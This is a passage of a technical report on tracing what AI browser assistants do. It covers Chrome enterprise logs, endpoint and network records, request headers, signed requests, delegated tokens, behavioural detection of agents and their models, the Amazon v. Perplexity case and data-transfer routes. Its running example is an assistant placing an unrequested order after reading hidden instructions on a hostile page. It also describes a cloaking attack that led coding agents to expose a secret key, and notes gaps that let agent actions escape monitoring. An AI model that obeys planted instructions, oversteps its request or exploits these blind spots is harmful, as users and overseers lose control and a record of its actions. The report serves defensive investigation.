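Suppose the manager asks an assistant to copy a customer's details from a Google Doc into a customer database at crm.example.net. The company has a data-loss-prevention rule, which inspects content that users paste, upload or download and logs or blocks it. If the assistant pastes the details, the event might look like this, using the attributes in Google's *Chrome log events*:

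| Attribute | Value in this example | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Sensitive data transfer | Requires Chrome Enterprise Premium and a matching rule |
| Trigger type | Web content upload | Names the type of action, not who performed it |
| URL | Page on crm.example.net | Only for activity that produces an event |
| Tab URL | Same page | Differs from URL only for downloads |
| Referral URLs | Pages that led to the event | May expose a redirect, but does not explain it |
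| Source | Address of the Google Doc | May be only "clipboard", Incognito mode or another profile |
| Destination | Page on crm.example.net | Covers uploads, file transfers, and copy and paste |
| Source web app signed-in account | Manager's Google address | Paste events and Google Accounts only |
| Web app signed-in account | Blank | Google Accounts only, so the database login is missing |
| Event result | Detected | Result of the company's rule, not the website's response |

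The source and destination are the most useful for following data between sites. The account attributes help check whose data moved, but only for Google Accounts, so this event would not show whether the assistant had signed in to the customer database with the wrong account.

The August 2026 documentation has no attribute showing whether a person or an assistant acted. Google defines the trigger type as the user action that caused the event, such as uploading a file or printing a page. The user-agent string identifies the browser, which is the same in both cases. The closest match is "Actor application name", which can show the app that performed an action, its client ID under OAuth (a standard for giving apps access to accounts), and whether it was impersonating a user. An assistant that clicks in a page uses the person's existing session instead of its own OAuth access, so this attribute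 probably won't identify it.

Chrome marks the assistant's visits with an icon in the browsing history, which Tarre describes as an audit trail for both workers and administrators. An investigator who can open the history can use the icon, but a detection rule that runs on exported log events cannot, because the export doesn't include it. Google planned to release Chrome every two weeks from September 2026, according to its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*, so administrators should check the export periodically for a new attribute that identifies these visits.

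A larger problem is that much of what an assistant does produces no log event. The sensitive-data event covers content that a user uploads, downloads, prints or pastes. Google lists no event for typing in a text box, clicking a button or submitting an ordinary form. If the assistant typed the customer's details into the database instead of pasting them, the rule would probably not fire. The unrequested paper order, made with a click, would probably produce no event either.

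Google has been closing some of these gaps. It planned to extend its data controls to drag-and-drop from Chrome 148, so that users could no longer avoid a rule on pasting by dragging text instead. Tarre also describes data-loss-prevention tools for agent workflows that can block unauthorised transfers of sensitive data to public language models. Those tools cover data going into a model, but the customer's details would still have to go from the model to another website. A company should test that second transfer with harmless data in each assistant it allows.

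A logged event may not show that the action succeeded. Chrome logs attempts to upload content, so an upload that fails because of a server error, a lost connection or a user cancelling can leave the same kind of entry as one that succeeds. An investigator therefore needs confirmation from the receiving site that the transfer happened.

Sign-in reporting has a similar weakness. Chrome can report only successful sign-ins on domains the administrator has chosen, and only if its Password Manager is on. An emailed sign-in link, like the one Trail of Bits used to put a victim into an attacker's account, involves no password, so Chrome might not report it as a sign-in.

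A company can improve coverage with rules for particular sites. Chrome Enterprise Premium logs an event when someone tries to open a URL that matches a data-protection rule, so a rule that records without blocking could cover payroll, banking and the main supplier accounts. In *AI-powered workflows* (Rafa, 2026), a Google community manager recommends starting the product in audit mode to learn what users need before enforcing anything. For the paper order, such a rule would record at least the time of the visit, which an investigator could compare with the assistant's history.

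Google keeps Chrome log events for six months, according to its *Data processing for Chrome Enterprise*. That would have covered the nearly twelve weeks that the false Philadelphia tip went unnoticed. But the search page shows only the last seven days by default, so someone looking into an old complaint may wrongly conclude that nothing happened unless they change the date range.

### Extensions and other programs on the device

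The easiest device record to collect is a list of installed extensions. Google keeps its report on Chrome apps and extensions for 12 months, twice as long as it keeps the log events, and a separate event records each extension's installation. These records show which laptops could have run an assistant on a given day. Digital Matters notes that OpenAI's extension also works in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, so an inventory of Chrome alone will miss some laptops.

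Chrome Enterprise Premium can also record when an extension reads cookies, when it creates, changes or closes tabs, and which remote hosts it contacts. For extensions that did not come from Google's store, it gives file names and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, so it can identify a known extension even under a new name. Still and Berschadski present this telemetry as a way to detect anomalous agent activity.

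Google designed several of these signals to expose cookie theft and browser hijacking, and they fit assistants imperfectly. When an assistant opens six tabs to compare prices, for example, the tab records may resemble those of a hijacker. The documented signals also don't cover Chrome's page debugger, which developers use to test websites and extensions can use to send clicks and key presses. OpenAI's extension may ask for access to this debugger. An investigator might therefore see that the extension opened a tab at 10:14 and closed it at 10:16, but not that it pressed "Place order" in between.

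The Chrome release notes from March 2026 list a planned feature that would monitor how extensions inject code into pages and read data from them, with an early preview due in Chrome 148. This could show that an extension had read the customer's record, but it probably won't capture everything the extension read, because Google filters the signals to protect browser performance. Extension telemetry is unlikely to help with Gemini, because Gemini is built into Chrome.

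Other programs can also operate the browser. Many companies run endpoint-monitoring software, which records each program that starts, the program that launched it and the command line. In Willison's case, where a coding agent opened Firefox without being told to use a browser, such a record could have linked Firefox to the agent. If Firefox or Chrome is already open, a newly launched copy often passes the address to the running browser and exits, so the trace may be a process that lasted less than a second.

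Some programs use remote debugging, an interface that lets one program control a browser from another. A launch might look like this:

```
chrome --remote-debugging-port=9222 --user-data-dir=/tmp/agent-profile
```

The first switch opens a control channel on port 9222, and the second sets the folder where Chrome keeps its cookies and settings. An investigator can look for these switches in the process log and then for the program that connected to the port. A new folder probably means the assistant started without the user's sessions, while a copy of the user's profile may have carried over some sign-ins.

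This connection normally stays inside the laptop, so the office firewall doesn't detect it. A program can also connect to the browser through a direct pipe, which leaves no open port to find. In Chromium browsers, the RemoteDebuggingAllowed policy can turn off remote debugging. OpenAI's Atlas documentation listed this policy among seven officially supported settings. Companies that don't need remote debugging should probably disable it, since this would mainly affect software developers and testers.

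Desktop assistants can also work through a browser extension. For example, a user with Claude Desktop and Claude in Chrome installed can start a task in the desktop app and let it continue in the browser. The request is then in the desktop app while the clicks happen in the browser, so an endpoint record needs to cover both programs to show what the user wanted and what the website received.

### What the network shows

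Websites and assistants mostly encrypt their traffic, so an office network usually records the time, the amount of data and the host at the other end, but not the content. Anthropic's administrator page lists claude.ai, api.anthropic.com and platform.claude.com for the extension's chat traffic. The extension also connects to bridge.claudeusercontent.com, which Claude Desktop uses too. Traffic to these hosts just before a request to the supplier could come from an assistant placing the order, or from a manager who asked Claude a question and then placed the order personally.

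Some companies decrypt traffic at a proxy, a server between employees and the internet. The proxy could record the prompt, the model's reply and the form sent to the supplier, but it would also collect passwords and private messages unless the company excluded them. Without text recognition, a rule that searches text for customer names will miss any that appear in screenshots.

Most of this evidence is missing when the browser runs in the provider's cloud. The office network can record traffic between the user and the provider, but not the provider's connection to the supplier. The laptop has no page visits, extension calls or browser process for that task, and a data-loss-prevention rule in local Chrome has nothing to inspect. The site still receives a request, but it comes from the provider's network, so searching the site's logs for the laptop's address would not find it.

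Google notes that Gemini Spark's browsing data may end up in both the local browser and a remote one, because Spark can switch browsers partway through a task. If the user clicks Stop while Spark is using auto browse, Gemini tries to work out how to continue, and may use the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user must separately click Stop in Spark's text box. So if local activity ends at 10:16, the task may still have continued remotely.

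### Claims to separate people from assistants

Chrome's logs do not show whether a person or an AI agent took an action, so security vendors sell products that they say can. In *LayerX Announces The First Dedicated Solution for Agentic Browser Protection*, Eshed (2026), the chief executive of LayerX, claims that LayerX can tell the two apart and apply different rules to each, such as stopping only the agent from pasting sensitive data. The announcement does not explain the method or give an error rate, and no independent test appears to have been published.

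The claim that security software can tell an assistant from a person is plausible for some products. Software inside a browser might recognise an assistant's extension, or notice clicks that did not come from a mouse or keyboard. Detection is harder when the assistant controls the whole desktop, or when a person takes over partway through a form and then hands it back. A useful test would have people and several assistants complete the same tasks, including these handovers, and would report how often the software mistakes one for the other. Mistaking a person for an assistant could block legitimate work, and mistaking an assistant for a person would hide the activity that the customer bought the product to see.

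As Eshed writes, an assistant's sidebar is not part of the web page's DOM (document object model), the browser's working representation of a page, so a script in the supplier's page ordinarily cannot read it. He also writes that tools inspecting web traffic do not reach the sidebar, but this needs qualifying because the sidebar has to communicate with a model, usually over the network. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic states that the chat traffic uses its existing endpoints and that a customer's controls on those endpoints apply.

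### A minimum event record

An organisation could avoid much of this guesswork if each assistant produced one structured record for every action that can change something or move data. For the unrequested order, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "e-0193",
  "task_id": "t-0042",
  "time": "2026-12-03T10:14:27.310Z",
  "user": "manager@example.org",
  "device": "laptop-17",
  "browser_location": "local",
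  "actor": "assistant",
  "assistant": "ExampleAssistant 4.2",
  "request": "Compare prices for A4 paper",
  "page": "https://shop.example.com/cart",
  "site_account": "office-881",
  "content_ref": "page-snapshot-7731",
  "action": "click",
  "target": "Place order",
  "data_sources": [],
  "confirmation": "not_requested",
  "outcome": "sent"
}
```

A reviewer can see the problem from the request, the action and the target. The actor field shows that the manager didn't make the click, and the confirmation field shows that nobody approved it. The content reference points to a stored copy of what the model received, which the reviewer can check for planted instructions.

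The table lists what each field should hold and which current products fill it. "Claude" means a Cowork session that reaches the Compliance API, "ChatGPT" means the Chrome extension, and "Chrome" means Chrome log events. Edge's Agent Mode and Comet have no entries because their action-level exports are unconfirmed.

| Field | What it should hold | Products that fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and task IDs | One ID per action and one shared by the whole task | Claude has message and session IDs; Chrome has no task ID |
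| Time | Time of the action, with time zone | Claude; Chrome |
| User and device | Verified person and machine | Claude has the user; Chrome has both |
| Browser location | Local or provider's cloud | None confirmed |
| Actor and assistant | Person, assistant or unknown, with product and version | Claude identifies tool calls; Chrome's history marks Gemini, but its log events do not |
| Request | User's words, including later changes | Claude; Gemini's activity page for the user; ChatGPT export unconfirmed |
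| Page | Full address after redirects | Chrome for logged events; Claude where a tool call includes it |
| Site account | Account that the website recognised | Chrome for Google Accounts only |
| Content reference | Link to the text or image that the model received | Claude in part; ChatGPT stores it, but export is unconfirmed |
| Action and target | Command and the button, field or file it affected | Claude; Chrome for transfers only; ChatGPT export unconfirmed |
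| Data sources | Origins of any data entered or sent | Chrome for pastes and uploads |
| Confirmation | Not requested, approved, refused or taken over, and by whom | None confirmed |
| Outcome | Blocked, attempted, sent or accepted | Chrome has the rule's result, but acceptance needs the website |

The actor field needs an "unknown" value. Software that cannot tell who clicked should not default to "person", because an investigator would then treat a guess as evidence. The assistant should record a separate event each time the user takes over a task or hands it back.

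The confirmation field should name the person or automatic check that approved the action, and keep the wording that a person saw. Google aims to ask the user before Gemini sends a message, modifies data or submits a web form, and may make the user take over to finish a payment, accept terms or create an account. In Claude's Cowork side panel, the default is "Automatically approve", under which Claude assesses each action and carries out those it considers lower-risk. A log could record both a user's confirmation in Gemini and Claude's automatic approval as "approved", so a yes-or-no field would not show whether a person agreed.

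Some fields would contain sensitive material, so the event should point to page content in a protected store instead of copying it. Hashes can help match values without revealing them. But a plain hash of a zip code offers little protection, because anyone can hash every possible zip code and compare the results. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret value, prevents this as long as that value stays secret.

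Based on the published documentation, a company can currently get closest to a complete record probably by using Claude's newer side panel on an Enterprise plan, in managed Chrome with Enterprise Premium. Anthropic's export would supply the request and the tool calls, and Chrome would add the device and the source of pasted data. The company would have to match the two sets of records by user and time, because they share no task ID. It would also lack a confirmed record of approvals, and on most sites other than Google's it would not know which account the assistant had used.

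## What websites and identity providers can see

The supplier's records show which account ordered the ten boxes of paper and whether the order went through, both of which are missing from the evidence on the manager's laptop. The records usually do not show whether the manager or the assistant clicked the button.

### Why an assistant looks like its user

Amazon is suing to keep Perplexity's Comet browser out of its online store, and a brief in the case explains why a website may be unable to tell an assistant's actions from its user's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in the case, along with Mozilla and others. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant feature inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. When the user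 visits Amazon, only the browser contacts Amazon's servers, and it sends the usual cookie whether the user or the assistant chose the page. Amazon itself said it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

The request also comes from the usual network address and from a browser with much the same fingerprint. A browser fingerprint is a combination of details that a page's scripts can read, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. It can be distinctive enough for a site to recognise a returning visitor without a cookie. An assistant running in the manager's Chrome shares most of these details. Even a separate AI browser can be hard to spot. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that many assistants use a Chromium-based browser with a generic user-agent string.

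Websites may still see small differences between an assistant's browsing and a person's. Zychlinski (2025) points out in *A Whole New World* that a page can probe for files that an extension loads, or for marks left by automation software. However, people who install an assistant's extension also browse by hand, so finding the extension does not show that the assistant made a particular click.

A cloud browser, with its own session and the provider's network address, is much easier to tell apart from the user.

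### Sign-in logs and audit logs

Many companies use an identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, to check employees' sign-ins and confirm their identities to other sites. The identity provider keeps a sign-in log. Each website may also keep an application audit log of what an account did there, such as placing an order or exporting a customer list.

The sign-in log reveals little about what the assistant does in a session that is already open. If the manager signed in to the supplier's site on Monday and the assistant placed the order on Thursday, the log may contain only Monday's entry. A new entry can appear when the assistant opens another application, because the identity provider can sign the browser in without asking for the password again. If the manager asked for the price of paper and the log shows a sign-in to the payroll system two minutes later, somebody should investigate,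 even if every field in the entry matches the manager.

The table compares entries caused by an assistant with those that the manager would normally leave. Exact fields vary between products.

| Log | Field | Assistant in the user's browser | Assistant in a cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Account | Same | Same |
| Sign-in | Time | No new entry if the session is open | New entry when the user signs in there |
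| Sign-in | Password, passkey or second factor | Same | May differ |
| Sign-in | Network address and location | Same | Provider's data centre |
| Sign-in | Device identifier | Same | Missing or unfamiliar |
| Sign-in | Browser and operating system | Usually the same | Usually different |
| Audit | Account | Same | Same |
| Audit | Session identifier | Same as for the user's own clicks | Different |
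| Audit | Action and affected record | Same type of entry | Same type of entry |
| Audit | Timing and order of actions | May differ | May differ |
| Audit | Mouse, typing and scrolling | May differ | May differ |
| Audit | Agent's name or signature | Present only if the assistant declares it | Present only if the assistant declares it |

Because the manager and the assistant share a session identifier, the audit log mixes their actions into one sequence when both use the same site at once. The manager might, for example, check a delivery in one tab while the assistant compares prices in another. Nearly every audit log includes timing, but few include mouse movements or agent signatures. Site operators who want this evidence have to start collecting it before an incident.

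Sites can also create better evidence by asking for a fresh check before important actions, such as accepting new bank details. The check can use a passkey, a sign-in key that the user normally unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The resulting log entry is good evidence that a person was present, but it doesn't prove that the person noticed what the assistant had typed into the form.

### What the Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site headers reveal

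Browsers already give websites some information about where a request started, mainly so that sites can reject cross-site request forgery by malicious pages.

The Origin header gives the origin of the page that sent the request. Browsers include it with POST submissions, such as most orders, but leave it out of most ordinary page loads. The Sec-Fetch-Site header describes how the page that started the request is related to the destination. Its value can be `same-origin`, `same-site` (different origins within one site) or `cross-site`. It is `none` when no page started the request, as when someone types an address or opens a bookmark.

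Scripts on a page cannot change either header. Suppose a malicious page at deals.example.net tries to order paper in the manager's name. The order would arrive with these headers:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example.com
Origin: https://deals.example.net
Sec-Fetch-Site: cross-site
```

The supplier can reject this request because its own order form would never produce it. The session cookie would often be missing too, since browsers now withhold many cookies from cross-site submissions.

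Now suppose that hidden text on deals.example.net persuades the manager's assistant to place the order. The assistant opens the supplier's site, fills in its form and clicks its button:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example.com
Origin: https://shop.example.com
Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin
```

These headers are accurate because the supplier's own page sent the request. They identify that page but contain nothing about the text that influenced the model. A click by the manager would have produced the same headers.

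The earlier request that opened the supplier's site may contain a weak clue. If the assistant followed a link from deals.example.net, the request's `Sec-Fetch-Site` header would be `cross-site`, but it would be the same for a visit from any search engine. If the assistant entered the address directly, the header would normally be `none`, as it would for a bookmark.

A related header, Sec-Fetch-User, accompanies page loads that start with a user's click or key press. It may be missing when an assistant clicks by running a script, but it is always missing from the background requests that many sites use to send orders without loading a new page. Some assistants send clicks through the browser's debugging interface, and the browser may treat these as the user's own.

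The headers can still help an investigator rule out some explanations. If the disputed order has a `same-origin` value, forgery from another site is unlikely, which leaves the manager, an assistant or malicious code on the supplier's own page. This holds only for requests from a real browser, because a thief who has copied the cookie into another program can write any headers. Sites often check these headers without storing them, though storing them for orders, payments and account changes would take little space.

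### Signed requests

Sites would have to infer less if assistants identified themselves. An assistant could put its name in the user-agent string, but any program can copy that name. HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9421 in 2024, are harder to fake. The sender signs chosen parts of a request, such as the host and path, with a private key. The site checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a signed part.

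RFC 9421 leaves open how a site should find the key and what the signature means. Web Bot Auth, a set of proposals that an IETF working group took up in 2025, fills in these details for automated visitors. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own domain, and each signed request points to them. The extra headers might look like this, with the key name and signature shortened:

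```
Signature-Agent: "https://assistant.example.net"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796292867;expires=1796292927;
  keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOwHdyH...:
```

The `Signature-Input` header lists the signed parts, which here are the destination host (`@authority` in the standard) and the agent's identity. The signature expires after 60 seconds. If the supplier verifies the signature, it can record that someone holding assistant.example.net's key signed a request to its site.

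That is useful, but the signature does not cover the path or the body, so anyone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same host within the minute. For orders and payments, a site should also ask the agent to sign the method, the path and a digest of the body, and to include a single-use number. Even then, the signature would identify the agent but not show whether the manager had asked for the order.

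Signing is also easier in a provider's cloud than on a user's laptop, because the provider can keep the private key on its own servers. If a local assistant stored the same key, another program on the laptop might extract it and sign its own requests. Giving each device a separate key would limit the damage but could let websites track the device. The provider could instead sign each request remotely, but this would add delay and reveal more of the user's browsing to the provider.

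Adoption so far fits this pattern. OpenAI's cloud-based ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. That year Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, launched a signed-agents programme, and ChatGPT agent was among its first members. Amazon's cloud division also began previewing signatures for the browser it rents to agent developers. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that bot-detection companies had begun to implement Web Bot Auth, but they still described it as emerging and noted that not every agent identified itself.

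Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon complained in September that Muse, Meta's new assistant, does not identify itself while browsing. A site should therefore not treat a missing signature as evidence that a person is present.

Signatures can also expose scripts that pose as AI agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) warns that ordinary scripts can do this using agent tools, perhaps to get access that a site grants only to agents. Even if a script copied an agent's behaviour, it could not produce the agent's signature without the right key.

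### Tokens that name both user and agent

A signed request identifies the agent, while the cookie sent with it identifies the account. A delegated token can name both, and can also limit what the agent may do. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, provides a standard way to do this. The assistant presents a token that represents the user and another that represents itself, and the identity provider issues a new one for a particular service. Its contents might be:

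```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.org",
  "aud": "https://shop.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.org",
  "act": {"sub": "https://assistant.example.net"},
  "scope": "catalogue.read",
  "exp": 1796293467
}
```

The `sub` field names the manager, and the `act` field, called the actor claim, names the assistant. The supplier could store both in its audit log. The `scope` field lets the assistant read the catalogue but not place orders. If the assistant tried to buy paper, the log should show a refused request, which would be a clear sign of an unexpected action.

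The actor claim is optional. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the service receives a token that identifies only the user. As with a cookie, a site that accepts such a token can't tell from it whether the user or an assistant is acting. If one assistant passes work to another, the actor claim can preserve the chain by containing an earlier actor claim. The standard requires services to base access decisions on only the user and the current actor, so the earlier names serve mainly as a record.

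Delegated tokens have made less progress than signed requests on ordinary websites. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in 2025 to give agents their own identities in a company's directory, which can help with business applications that accept tokens. But a browser assistant doesn't need a token to click through a normal web page, because it can use the user's cookie. There is no public sign that the main browser assistants attach an actor claim to those clicks. A supplier that wanted an actor claim would probably have to offer agents a separate interface and get them to use it.

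### Recognising an assistant by its behaviour

If an assistant does not identify itself, a site can try to identify it from how it uses the page. Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded visitors' typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven assistants, including Comet, Claude for Chrome and the now-closed Atlas, each visited it 1,000 times to book flights, shop or post in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks.

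Some assistants pasted text where people would type it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped words, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven assistants, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. Browser fingerprints helped little when several assistants shared the same one.

The experiment is less informative about how often a site would mistake a person for an assistant. The students supplied 546 visits, and the researchers set aside about a fifth of them (roughly 109) for testing. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on those visits, its true error rate for people could still be nearly 3% (3/109). Students at one university also do not represent everyone who shops online. People who use screen readers or password managers, for example, may paste text or move around a page much as an assistant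 does.

Existing detectors miss assistants partly because they have only two categories, human and bot. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. Three of them classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. New classifiers with a third category for AI agents identified every agent session.

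The classifiers relied on mouse and scrolling events that a physical device would produce but the automation software did not, rather than on anything about how Claude reasons. The perfect result may also partly reflect a difference in tasks, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block bots, while Claude filled in forms, read articles and searched the web.

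*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also reports 100% accuracy for six agent frameworks. Its method combines behaviour with details of how each system sets up encrypted connections and assembles its requests. Those network details should be less helpful for an assistant inside the user's own browser, because the browser makes the connection.

Despite these results, *Proof-of-Agentness* said in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether AI agents behave differently from both people and ordinary bots. That seems fair for the open web. The experiments show that a site can recognise particular assistants on tasks like those it trained on, but a real shop also has to deal with new products and unusual customers.

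### Identifying the model behind the clicks

Once a site has decided that a visitor is an assistant, it may also be able to tell which AI model is in control. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this in May 2026 with 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked on 1,050 tasks in four sets, two of which involved finding answers on Wikipedia and two shopping on Amazon.

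All the models used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and turns its commands into clicks. A script recorded each click, scroll, key press and page change to the millisecond. The researchers converted each recording into 41 measurements, such as the average pause between actions and the share of clicks that landed on links. They trained classifiers to identify the model and tested them on tasks not used in training.

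The results are F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's sessions it identifies. The highest score, 96%, was for one easily recognised model, Seed-2.0-Lite. Averaged over all 14 models, the best type of classifier scored between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks. Random guessing would score about 7%, so the models do leave distinctive traces, but a site would still often name the wrong model.

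The classifier's average score also rose with the number of recorded events, from 27% after 10 to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. An assistant reordering a familiar product might finish before the site has recorded enough events to identify the assistant's model.

Classifiers scored lower on tasks, sites and harnesses that were not in their training data. A classifier trained on one of the Wikipedia task sets scored only 41% to 50% on the other, and scores fell to 26% to 30% when it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse. In a six-model test, scores on an unfamiliar harness fell to 10% to 21%, which is about the level of chance. Training on both harnesses brought scores back up to 74% to 81%. A site could therefore keep its classifier useful only by collecting new examples as products change.

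The classifier also had trouble recognising when a session came from a new model. The researchers left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether the classifier could recognise that model's sessions as unfamiliar. For most models it did better than chance, but not reliably. It did worse than chance for Seed-2.0-Lite on three of the four task sets, even though that model was the easiest to identify when it was included in training.

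The study included no human visitors or other bots because it assumed that the site had already detected an assistant. In practice, if a detector mistook the manager for an assistant, a classifier limited to 14 models would still attribute the manager's session to one of them.

These behavioural signals can also change when a routine product update alters an assistant's timing or the way it fills in forms, or when an operator alters them deliberately to avoid recognition. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays sharply reduced classifier accuracy, although retraining on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy. A supplier should therefore record a behavioural match as a probability, with the classifier's version, and never as a confirmed identification.

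### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not permitted to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

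Amazon argues that businesses should be able to decide whether to deal with outside assistants. After Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps making purchases for customers should operate openly and respect such decisions. The spokesperson compared this to how food-delivery apps work with restaurants. Amazon has also raised security concerns. If unexpected purchases were common, a shop that could identify assistants' orders could spot the pattern, warn customers and handle refunds more fairly.

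Perplexity replies that an assistant acts only at the user's request and has the same permissions as the user. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes this position from the company's blog. Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* quotes a stronger statement from Perplexity, that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". On this view, a shop has no right to ask about a customer's assistant.

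Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, which assistants don't look at. EFF worries more broadly that letting website owners restrict the tools people use would harm competition. For instance, a shop could block assistants that compare its prices with a rival's.

Both companies have obvious commercial interests, but each has a reasonable point. Amazon needs to know how an order was placed, but that need does not by itself justify blocking the assistant. Perplexity's objection to blocking does not explain why Amazon should be unable to tell afterwards which orders Perplexity's software placed. However, once an assistant identifies itself for the audit log, the shop can use the same signal to block it.

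The courts have so far decided only the narrower question of who accesses a website under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an AI assistant acts for a user. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon users' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, that the assistant is a tool and not a person, and that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. It therefore concluded that the user accessed the site.

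The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms for users. The ruling neither requires assistants to identify themselves nor protects those that don't. The court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

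Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers. The accusation matters because the August decision depended on which computers had contacted Amazon. In the latest ruling, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026).

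Most audit logs already list an assistant's actions under the user's account, which matches the Ninth Circuit's view that the user accessed the site. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers instead. If it could, a person whose assistant did something unexpected would have a strong reason to keep the assistant's own history, because the shop's log would list the action only under their account.

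### Pages that only assistants see

A site that can recognise assistants can show them different content. Website operators call this cloaking, and some have long used it to show search engines one page and visitors another. A hostile site could show people an ordinary product page and give assistants a copy with hidden instructions.

Zychlinski tested the idea on a small internal website with technical documentation. When the server detected an AI agent, it replaced the documentation with a request for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The test used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three. This shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about today's browser assistants. The models date from 2025, and a coding tool can run commands that read such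 a key, which an assistant confined to web pages ordinarily cannot do.

A site that knows which model an assistant uses could make such an attack more effective. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe how the site could choose instructions already known to work against that model and hide them from every other visitor. They also suggest that a site could serve confusing pages that make an expensive model do a lot of unnecessary work at the user's expense, but they did not test either attack.

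Cloaking can also mislead an investigation. Suppose the manager's assistant placed the paper order after reading a hostile review site. A security analyst who opened the same address in an ordinary browser would find a harmless page and might conclude that the assistant had overreached. The analyst needs a copy of the page the model received. If none exists, visiting the site again with the same assistant, using a test account that holds no real data, may retrieve the hidden version. A normal page would not prove that the site had been harmless, because the operator could have removed the instructions or aimed them at a different model.

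Zychlinski recommends that assistants vary their fingerprints so that hostile sites cannot recognise them, which is nearly the opposite of what Amazon wants. As a partial compromise, assistants could sign requests only to sites the user or employer has chosen, such as the company's bank and main suppliers. Those sites would get a reliable audit record. An unfamiliar review site would get no signature, though it could still try to recognise the assistant from its behaviour.

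## Tracing data from one site to another

When an assistant enters a customer's address in a supplier's order form, the supplier's log records the address but not where the assistant got it. To trace the transfer, an investigator has to connect a read on one site with a write on another. This is easiest when the data stays unchanged and the browser logs the route it took. But an assistant often rewords data along the way, and several of the routes it can use leave little trace in the browser.

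### Six routes

Browsers record pastes and file uploads best. For pastes that match a rule, Chrome's log can include the source and destination pages, as in the earlier example. For files, Google lists a content hash among the log's attributes. If a download from one site and an upload to another have the same hash, the assistant moved the same file. But editing even one character changes the hash. Chrome also reports files it could not scan, such as those that are too large or password-protected. For these, the log shows that a file moved but not whether it was sensitive.

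An assistant can also type the text into a form, and Chrome has no documented event for typing. Or the assistant can put data in a web address, such as `https://deals.example.net/search?q=Okafor`. The data then leaves as soon as the browser requests the page, before anyone submits a form.

The last two routes are harder to follow. An assistant may read an address on Monday, keep it in its conversation history or saved memory, and enter it on another site on Thursday. A search for reads and writes a few minutes apart would miss this. If the assistant is connected to a service such as the user's email account, its provider's servers can fetch the data directly. The browser then never opens the mailbox, so its history contains only the later write.

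| Route | Record that should capture it | Record that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Paste | Chrome data-protection event, if a rule matches | Network log, unless a proxy decrypts traffic |
| File upload | Chrome event with file hash; receiving site's log | Hash comparison, if the assistant edited the file |
| Typed form text | Assistant's tool calls; receiving site's form records | Chrome data-protection events |
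| URL parameter | Browser history; receiving server's log | Rules that inspect only pastes and uploads |
| Memory or context | Assistant's full history, including earlier chats | Browser log, until the assistant writes the data somewhere |
| Connected service | Provider's tool-call record; the service's audit log | Browser and device records of the read |

Only the assistant's own history could cover all six, but many customers cannot export it in full, as the earlier product comparison showed.

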